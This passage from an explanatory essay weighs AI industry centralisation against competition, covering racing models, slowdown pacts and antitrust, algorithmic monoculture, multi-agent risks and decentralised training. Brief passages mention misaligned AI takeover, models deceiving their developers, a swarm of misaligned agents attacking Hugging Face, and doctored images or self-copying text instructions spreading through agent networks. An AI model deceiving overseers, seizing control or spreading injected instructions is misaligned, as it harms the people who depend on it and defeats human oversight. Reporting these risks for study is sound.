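These percentages depend on three assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish determines the whole outcome, that only the winner's carelessness can hurt anyone, and that no law or treaty restrains the teams. The first assumption doesn't fit the AI market so far, in which several developers have stayed close together and finishing second has paid well. It would fit much better if the leader could use its AI model to build the next one faster and stay ahead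 permanently.

The model also understates the risk from a single developer. A lone team has no competitors, so it would choose complete safety, which by assumption removes all risk. A real monopolist could take every precaution it knew of and still misunderstand its own system. An AI that does what its owner wants also counts as a success in the model, even if the owner wants to become a dictator.

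### One Western project

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) considers the dangers that the racing model omits. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The note examines what would change if the United States merged its leading developers, or shut down all but one, instead of leaving several to compete.

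Merging Western developers into a single project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them.

Merging America's AI developers could either help or hurt the country in its race with China. Pooling their computing power might lengthen America's lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down later without losing it. A country that is a year ahead could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first, but a three-month lead would be too short for that. However, China might respond by merging its own developers. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project, as might a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips. Forethought also argues that a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China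 would find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, however large its lead.

Forethought is much more confident that merging developers into one project would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, which would make a coup easier. The project would have no competitors forcing it to sell its best models, so the rest of the world might get only weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can control one project much more tightly than five.

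The project could reduce this problem by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. But a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly has to do so only while its rules require it. Forethought said it had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks and balances.

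Information security is the other area where Forethought cannot tell whether centralising would help or harm. With several developers, a thief needs only one to be careless. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing their weights, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project would have fewer systems to guard, more money to protect them with and closer help from the intelligence agencies. But it would also be a far more tempting target, and rival states might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. It might also be harder to defend if it grew larger than the separate projects put together, with more staff to bribe and more buildings to enter.

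With these invented numbers, the merged project is still the safer choice unless its own risk of theft exceeds 41%. That advantage depends on the separate projects staying badly defended. Forethought expects that the American government could provide strong security for several companies or require it of them. If that cut each project's risk to 2%, the chance of at least one theft among five would be under 10%, and merging would bring much less benefit. Forethought adds that better defences would keep out many criminals and small states, but that China has the skill to overcome them and would have a stronger motive to try.

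Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralising would probably be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. That guess relies on Forethought's estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which it says is lower than many other people's.

Suppose a merger would reduce the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 10%. Someone who puts the original chance of takeover at 8% would expect the merger to lower it by 2 percentage points, which is less than the 5-point rise in the chance of dictatorship, and should oppose the merger. Someone who puts it at 40% would expect a 10-point reduction and should favour the merger. They could reach these opposite conclusions even if they agreed about everything else in Forethought's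 analysis.

Forethought thinks the quality of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. Five well-regulated companies would be safer than an unaccountable monopoly, but an accountable single project might be safer than five reckless companies. Both good versions need a competent government, so a country that couldn't regulate several companies should not expect to run a single project well.

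### Competing to be safer

Some precautions might help a developer win customers or staff, whereas in the racing model every precaution slows a team down. Forethought suggests that competitors have reasons to check one another's products for faults and to publish safety research to look responsible.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives recruitment as an example. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company, but a public case fits it. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, OpenAI quickly made the same promise.

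Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once, one towards good practice and one towards superintelligence, and that even its best practice is far from adequate. If so, getting every developer to match the safest company would not be enough to make AI safe.

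Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that companies have a strong incentive to correct their models because people won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. This incentive works for faults a customer would notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice. But buyers cannot easily check whether a model would deceive its own developer, and the victims of an accident may not be customers. Harm can also occur before there is a product to buy, as it did with the break-in at Hugging Face.

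### Harm without a culprit

Competition could also do harm even when every developer is careful and nobody wants to seize power. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that advises managers and becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that automate more outgrow the others and increasingly trade with one another, too fast for people to follow. These companies, which Critch calls a production web, slowly use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people understand what is happening, they rely on the companies too heavily to shut them down.

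"Multipolar" means that there are many centres of power, and Critch argues that no single one causes the disaster. A company that refused to automate would lose its customers to one that did. He tells the story twice, with managers replaced first in one version and engineers in the other, and both end the same way. Removing the worst company would therefore achieve little, because the same competitive pressure would push another company to behave the same way.

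Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to culture and politics in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Like Drago and Laine, they argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because institutions need people. In their account, that need could fade without anyone planning it, as firms switch to AI workers to save money, audiences gradually turn to songs, news and companions that AI makes for them, and governments come to rely on AI for advice and on AI companies for revenue.

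Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, voters might want a law to keep human managers in charge of companies. But by then, automated companies could be paying most of the taxes and threatening to move abroad, and AI systems could be producing much of the news that voters read about the law. People would still be able to vote, but their votes would have less and less effect.

Adding competitors may speed up the replacement of people with AI. A company with comfortable profits can afford to keep people in charge of its decisions, even if they are slower than AI. A company with many rivals and thin margins may have to automate those decisions or close. More rivals also mean that more parties must accept any common limit. But a monopoly is not a reliable remedy, because it can also raise its profits by replacing people, and its customers cannot go elsewhere.

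Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in an online discussion of Critch's essay that the story still depends on misaligned AI. If a company's AI truly served the company's owners, it would warn them that they were destroying their own water supply and help them find a way to stop. On this view, the remedy is to align AI systems with their users, and the number of developers matters much less.

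Kulveit and colleagues don't think alignment would be enough, because a warning leaves the competitive pressure in place. Fishing crews may know that they are emptying the sea, but a crew that stays in port only leaves more fish for the others. Christiano's side can answer that capable AI could also help the crews negotiate a quota and catch cheats. Sienicki and Sienicki's point about being able to take back delegated work also applies, but a single firm that did so might go bankrupt, so firms have to be able to do it together.

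### Attempts to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi points out that the signatories were requesting the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

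The signatories wrote that competitive pressure was too intense for any company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, yet all of them would prefer that everyone held back. A binding agreement solves the problem if each party can check that the others are keeping to it.

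On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed such an agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier company would admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

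Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, both backed Amodei. Musk added that research probably wouldn't slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would be a very different policy from Amodei's. It would protect the public from misuse for a while, but the race inside the companies would continue, and the gap between what insiders and everyone else could use would keep growing.

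The two governments that matter most were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins, and how the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had also called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Chinese reaction offers some support for Forethought's worry about provoking rivals, since even a plan to slow American companies looked hostile from Beijing when it came with those restrictions.

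On 29 September, leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. On 3 December, officials and the signatories set their first deadlines. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

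Some companies slowed down a little on their own, which we would not expect from the racing model. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began experimenting with waiting 14 days after training a new leading model before using it to improve later ones.

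These delays are short. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car. He regards the 14-day wait as barely touching the brake. If the most dangerous period lasted six generations of models, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic also released two frontier models in November, the month Amodei published his second essay.

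In that essay Amodei no longer relied on voluntary agreement. He called for a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and would let regulators block dangerous training or releases. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that compliance has to be compulsory, as it is in aviation, because a single company that ignored a voluntary scheme could endanger the public. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

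### Safety pact or cartel?

Such agreements are harder to make and keep when there are more developers. A group of n developers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which may need to settle differences and watch for cheating. Three developers form 3 pairs, while thirty form 435. A single defector might be enough to restart the race, and if each developer has an independent 95% chance of keeping its word, all three will do so 86% of the time, but all thirty only 21% of the time.

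A regulator can simplify the first problem, because thirty companies that answer to one authority need only thirty relationships. The second problem remains, though penalties make each company more likely to comply. Companies abroad are harder to regulate, so even with a national law, countries would still need to negotiate an international agreement.

The same conditions that make it easier for AI companies to agree on safety also make it easier for them to form a cartel. Three companies that can agree to delay a dangerous model can also agree to delay a useful one and keep charging for the old one. They could even agree to neglect safety. When European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology, their cooperation benefited the public at first, but it also gave them a chance to collude. They agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them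 about a billion dollars for it, according to Clubic.

American competition law bans agreements between rivals that restrict trade. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company under this law, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a legal waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers treat these remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

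Lawyers disagree about when AI companies can lawfully coordinate on safety. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only later at its motive. He thinks the companies would have been in a stronger legal position if they had worked out joint safety procedures and let any delays follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output in the long run and are lawful.

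Sharing technical information about threats is legally easier for AI companies than agreeing to slow down. American regulators said in 2014 that companies could properly exchange details of cyberattacks, but this didn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. The companies could therefore warn one another about a dangerous behaviour in their models at fairly low legal risk. A promise that none of them would train a larger model before June would be much riskier, although it is closer to what Amodei says is needed.

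Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption from competition law. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under such an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that start-ups, unlike big developers, can't absorb the fixed costs of complying with regulation.

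Amodei's November proposal partly answers Sacks, because it would apply only to frontier companies. But a start-up that reached the frontier would then face those costs for the first time, just as it began to threaten the leaders. Exempting smaller developers also reduces safety, because they can release models with few safeguards, and the more of them there are, the less a pact among the largest developers will achieve.

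Even critics who want a slowdown may not want the leading companies to run it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure encourages recklessness, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for limits. A company in that position could sincerely fear disaster and still profit from limits that kept it in the lead. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Three companies could agree on standards quickly, but nobody outside them would have a vote on whether those standards served the public or kept out new competitors.

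## Do many different AI systems serve people better than a few shared ones?

Companies that agreed on standards in good faith could still build AI that suits many people badly. They may not know how a mountain clinic gets its patients to hospital, or what a Māori school wants to teach. If everyone relies on the same few systems, they are all exposed to the same mistakes. These are reasons to want many different AI systems even if nobody abuses their power.

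### Knowledge that is hard to centralise

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case against gathering decisions in one place in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that nobody ever has all the information about people's wants and available resources that economists often assumed when they treated planning as a calculation. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and almost everyone has some that others lack. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling boats that would otherwise sail half empty. By the time such facts reached a planning office, many would be out of date. Hayek wanted the people with this knowledge to make the decisions themselves, and to use market prices to learn what they needed to know about everyone else.

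Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) apply similar reasoning to AI in *How AI Fails Us*. They object to the goal of building autonomous machines that outperform people at almost everything, because it puts huge sums under the control of a few engineers. They estimate that the billion dollars Microsoft invested through OpenAI to develop GPT-3, with a staff of about 150, gave each employee roughly as much capital to direct as a Soviet state planner had in 1975. They add that Soviet planners never had the control they claimed, because they couldn't see local details and so other people made many of the decisions in practice.

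Siddarth and colleagues also argue that central systems optimise for whatever they can measure. Social media companies, for example, maximised clicks, which are a poor guide to customer satisfaction. The researchers would rather fund many kinds of technology that help people work together and take part in setting goals, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. They also praise AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because it does something people are bad at and so makes medical researchers more useful.

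Siddarth and colleagues' claim that the pursuit of general intelligence is unproductive has held up poorly, since hundreds of millions of people now use general-purpose models. The comparison with Soviet planning is also loose. A Soviet factory manager was supposed to obey the plan, but a nurse can tell a chatbot that the road to the hospital floods every spring, and can ignore its advice if it still makes no sense. Hayek's argument is therefore more about who makes the decision than about who built the model. It applies most strongly when a ministry has one system decide thousands of cases by the same rule and the nurse cannot tell it about the road.

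### Languages and local control

Users can give a model a fact it lacks much more easily than they can teach it a language. An essay from Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that large AI companies have treated the world's languages as raw material for their own products, and that open-source developers have served speakers better. Its examples include BLOOM, which covers 46 languages, and Polyglot-Ko, which it considered the best model for Korean in 2024. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the Korean example is weak evidence of which model would serve Koreans best today.

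The essay also gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that uses open-source technology to build its own AI tools, partly to protect the Māori language and tribal knowledge. This example depends less on model quality, because even if a company in California one day sold a model that produced perfect Māori, Te Hiku would still have no say over what the company did with that knowledge.

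A community can control its own AI system without building it from scratch. A language with few speakers has little written text to train on, so a model for it may work better if it is adapted from a large shared model that has already learned from other languages. Adapting a model is also much cheaper than training a new one. But the adapted model is likely to keep many of the original's faults, so local versions of the same model may differ less than they seem to.

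### Three employers and one mistake

In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model and so share its errors. The word comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field of identical plants.

Suppose three employers use separate screening tools, and each tool wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the tools' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject the same good applicant is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three employers use the same tool, the chance is 20%. The table shows the results for 1,000 good applicants who apply to all three.

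| Employers that wrongly reject the applicant | Independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 people | 800 people |
| One | 384 people | 0 people |
| Two | 96 people | 0 people |
| All three | 8 people | 200 people |

Both columns contain 600 wrong rejections, so the shared tool is just as accurate. It also lets 800 people pass everywhere instead of 512. But all of its rejections fall on the same 200 people, who have nowhere left to apply. The two arrangements may look much the same to someone who counts only the average, but anyone who thinks the common good must include everyone will find the shared tool much worse.

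Using several tools protects applicants only to the extent that the tools' errors are independent. If all three tools misread the CVs of the same 10% of good applicants, perhaps because of an unusual layout, and each independently rejects one in nine of the rest, each tool still wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, but about 10% are now shut out everywhere. Using three tools then gives only about half the benefit it would if all their errors were independent.

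### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared tool can also lower the average quality of decisions, even when it is more accurate than what each firm would otherwise use. In the paper's model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiters or an algorithm that both can buy, then hires the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm's recruiters make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

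If two firms rank candidates with the same algorithm, whichever hires second has to take the second name on the list. If that firm used its own recruiters instead, it could often hire the first name on their list. When two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on one is usually a better choice than the second name on the other. A firm that uses the same algorithm as its rival gives up this advantage, but it may do so anyway because the algorithm is more accurate than its recruiters, which helps whenever it hires first. Some of that gain comes at the rival's expense, since a firm that chooses well leaves weaker candidates for the other.

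The next table shows the average value of each firm's hire when three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer. It uses one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. The recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time.

| | Firm B uses recruiters | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses recruiters | A gets 1.241, B gets 1.241 | A gets 1.230, B gets 1.272 |
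| Firm A uses the algorithm | A gets 1.272, B gets 1.230 | A gets 1.233, B gets 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it and get 1.233 each, although each would have got 1.241 if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

The loss in this example is less than 1%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which average value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, and it never occurs under some assumptions about how errors arise. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) later set an upper limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose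 a grave risk to overall welfare. The people a shared tool shuts out are therefore a stronger reason for concern than the average quality of hires.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, so employers who buy different models may not get independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. Because good models naturally agree on right answers, the paper compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong. In the 71-model collection, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs chose the same one 60% of the time on average,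 compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. In the 349-model collection, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Two models tended to make more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. So did two accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed, which suggests that models may become more alike as they improve. Some of this overlap may be less worrying than it looks, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

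They also had 20 models score 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the scores to simulate hiring. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same people and left out 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion, but far from all of it. Some of those left out may have been unsuitable for the job.

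Sharing a model looked better in a simulation where each firm had one job to fill. A firm whose first choice went elsewhere moved down its list, so about as many people found work whether or not firms shared a model. With one shared model, the most popular applicants received many offers and could choose the firm they liked best. People who applied to few firms, perhaps because they had little time, were also at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

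The firms themselves hired best when they used the newest models from five companies, even though these made more similar mistakes than models picked at random. At least in this simulation, greater accuracy helped them more than extra variety. They hired worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and real recruiters might overrule them.

AI models are also less reliable at checking one another when their errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An investigator who uses a rival company's model to look for hidden faults could run into the same problem. Using several chatbots doesn't necessarily give people a wide range of ideas either. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues,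 found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's did.

### Many suppliers with one weak point

Counting suppliers can make a market look more varied than it is. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

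Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a few similar models, because so few organisations can afford to train one (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). A weakness in a single model could then affect products from hundreds of companies.

If a thousand hospitals each run their own copy of the same open-weight model, control is decentralised, but the hospitals still form a monoculture. Conversely, a single company could sell several models designed to make different mistakes. That would provide variety without decentralisation, although customers would still depend on one supplier.

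Companies with different models can also share the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, cut many people off from ChatGPT, Claude and the social network X. A settings file sent to Cloudflare's machines around the world had grown too large for the software that read it. Someone who kept Claude's website as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once. Rival AI developers also depend on the same few cloud companies. A backup is therefore much more useful if it runs on different machines and uses a different connection, or if it relies on staff who can do the job by hand for a day.

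### What people gain by sharing

The Cloudflare failure also shows an advantage of central systems. Once engineers found the fault, they sent out an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the trouble began. A thousand separate operators with the same fault would each have had to find and fix it.

Sharing a model lets people pool their testing as well as spread the cost of training. Suppose there are 100 testers, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding a certain serious fault. If all of them examine one shared model, the chance that at least one finds it is 99.4%. If they instead split into groups of ten to examine ten models, each with its own serious fault, each group has only a 40% chance of finding the fault in its model. On average, six of the ten models will go into use with a serious fault.

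The shared model is safer in this example, but in the 0.6% of cases where the testers miss the fault, every user has it. The calculation also assumes that testers search independently. If they share the same training and checklist, a hundred of them may overlook a fault that one outsider would have noticed. Pooled testing is therefore most valuable for faults that people know how to look for, while variety offers more protection against unexpected ones.

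Operators can reduce the risk of a shared mistake by releasing changes gradually, one of the measures Hammond and colleagues suggest. An operator that sends each update to 1% of its customers a day before the rest will expose far fewer people to a bad update. Gradual release also delays urgent repairs, so the operator needs to be able to tell which repairs can't wait.

### Failures between systems

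Variety can be dangerous when AI systems have to work together, because rules that are sensible locally can conflict. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which they describe as requiring drivers to pull to the left. When the two copies shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the special training.

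The test was small and used a model that was already old, and a driver that knows which country it is in can follow that country's rule. Still, the test shows that systems well suited to their own places can cause trouble when they meet. Cars on the same road need to follow the same rule, and which rule they follow matters much less.

Small errors can also build up as information passes between systems. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested whether a model could still answer factual questions from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% per step, which an editor checking a single rewrite could easily miss. The same model did all the rewriting, so the errors came from the long chain of rewrites rather than from differences between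 models.

Connections can also spread attacks. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million AI agents. If the number of infected agents doubles in each round of contact, it reaches a million in about 20 rounds. An attack tailored to one model may fail on another, so a network of different models might slow the spread. But Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that instructions in ordinary text can also copy themselves from agent to agent, and most language models are built to follow instructions in text.

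Hammond and colleagues catalogue risks, and say they almost entirely leave out the possible benefits of having many systems, including decentralisation and greater robustness. Their results are a reason to test systems together before relying on them, but do not show that one large system would be safer, particularly since a single company may itself run thousands of interacting agents.

### What to share and what to vary

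Common standards are most useful when people need to coordinate. Hospitals need to read one another's records, for example, and a patient gains nothing from five incompatible formats. A shared format can also make variety easier, because a hospital can replace an AI model it dislikes without replacing all its records. Shared tests also support variety, because they let a small developer show that its product is as safe as a large developer's.

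Having many different AI systems is most useful when the right answer differs from place to place, or when a mistaken refusal would leave someone with no alternative. Employers and lenders could all use the same accurate model to screen applicants, provided that rejected applicants could appeal to someone who didn't start from the model's score. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, and an independent human reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of those who appeal. If everyone appeals, 4% of good applicants are still rejected. If the reviewer is instead another model that repeats half of the first one's mistakes, at least 10% are still rejected.

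A buyer therefore needs to know how often a second system fails on the same cases as the first, but few buyers can find this out themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that the organisations that publish model rankings also track how similar the models' errors are. They could use answers they already collect, since they usually put the same questions to every model.

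## Can AI without a central operator be held to account and stopped?

Cloudflare's engineers could repair a worldwide failure in about three hours because they controlled the machines that had failed. Some developers are now training AI models on computers owned by many people, partly so that no single company has that kind of control. If such a model did serious harm, it might be hard to find anyone responsible or anyone able to switch it off.

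### How scattered machines train one model

The chips in a data centre exchange updates several times a second while they train a model, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. Ordinary internet connections are much too slow for this. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that needs far fewer exchanges:

1. Every site starts with a copy of the same model.
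2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site sends the total change in every weight since the round began.
4. A program averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site for the next round.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00, and three sites finish with 1.04, 0.98 and 1.07. The changes are +0.04, −0.02 and +0.07, which average +0.03. In the simplest version, every site then starts the next round at 1.03. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which worked better in tests than plain averaging.

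A model with 10 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending that over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, 500 steps take about 83 minutes, and exchanging the weights once at the end adds less than three minutes. Exchanging them after every step would make the same work take almost 24 hours.

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues used eight sites to train a model with 150 million weights. It predicted text slightly better than a model trained with the same amount of data and computing but with updates exchanged at every step. Their largest model had only 400 million weights, though, and the method gets less efficient as sites are added. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites later research which found that going from one site to eight wasted about a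 third of the computing. A simple extrapolation suggests that training across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a central run.

Home connections are slower still. They typically upload at about 60 megabits per second, so the 20-gigabyte message would take 44 minutes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report a training run in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change took up 14 bits, 2 for its rough size and 12 for its position. Each site kept whatever it had not sent and added most of it to the next round. For the 10-billion-weight model, this method would cut the upload to about 36 seconds.

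Another approach is to split up the model itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) divided a model into seven consecutive stages and gave each participant one, small enough for a home computer with a good graphics card. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) goes further and gives each block of the model its own training target, so that a participant can work on one without waiting for the rest. Toth and Oprisa's company developed the method and ran the tests, which were small.

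### Federated learning and blockchain markets

DiLoCo is a variant of the averaging used in federated learning, designed to split work across machines with slow links between them. It is not meant to keep data with their owners, and a single company may own all the machines and data.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a training run across several sites "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it, and "decentralised" only if many people contribute computers without a central coordinator. Google and OpenAI have already trained leading models in more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses "decentralized" for a possible run across a dozen sites, even though one developer could control them all. That run would draw 10 gigawatts in total, about ten times as much as today's largest AI data centre.

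Blockchain-based markets for AI can pay people in digital tokens for supplying computing, data or models. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep and check together, so that none of them can alter it alone. Bittensor, the network that hosted Covenant-72B's training, consists of many smaller markets, each with an owner and a task, and pays tokens to those who do the task well. The payments may attract computers to a training run, but the training itself relies on methods like DiLoCo.

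Kersic and Turkanovic (2024) say in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* that programs on a blockchain could also take over the coordinating server's job in federated learning. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterweights and Complementarities*, see blockchain as a counterweight to AI's tendency to centralise, but concede that using a blockchain does not guarantee decentralisation.

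### What developers have built

The table compares four models trained over the internet. It gives the amount of computing for each as a multiple of INTELLECT-1's. This amount is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Training tokens | Computing | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
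| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1 | Approved participants |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.8 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 7.9 | Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 0.4 | Anyone whom the admission software accepted |

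Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was the largest training run over an open network, according to its developers. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a central cluster and released in 2023. LLaMA-2-70B did better on five of the other six tests that Lidin and colleagues report, but it was trained on nearly twice as much text. An open network has therefore roughly matched a model that was almost three years old.

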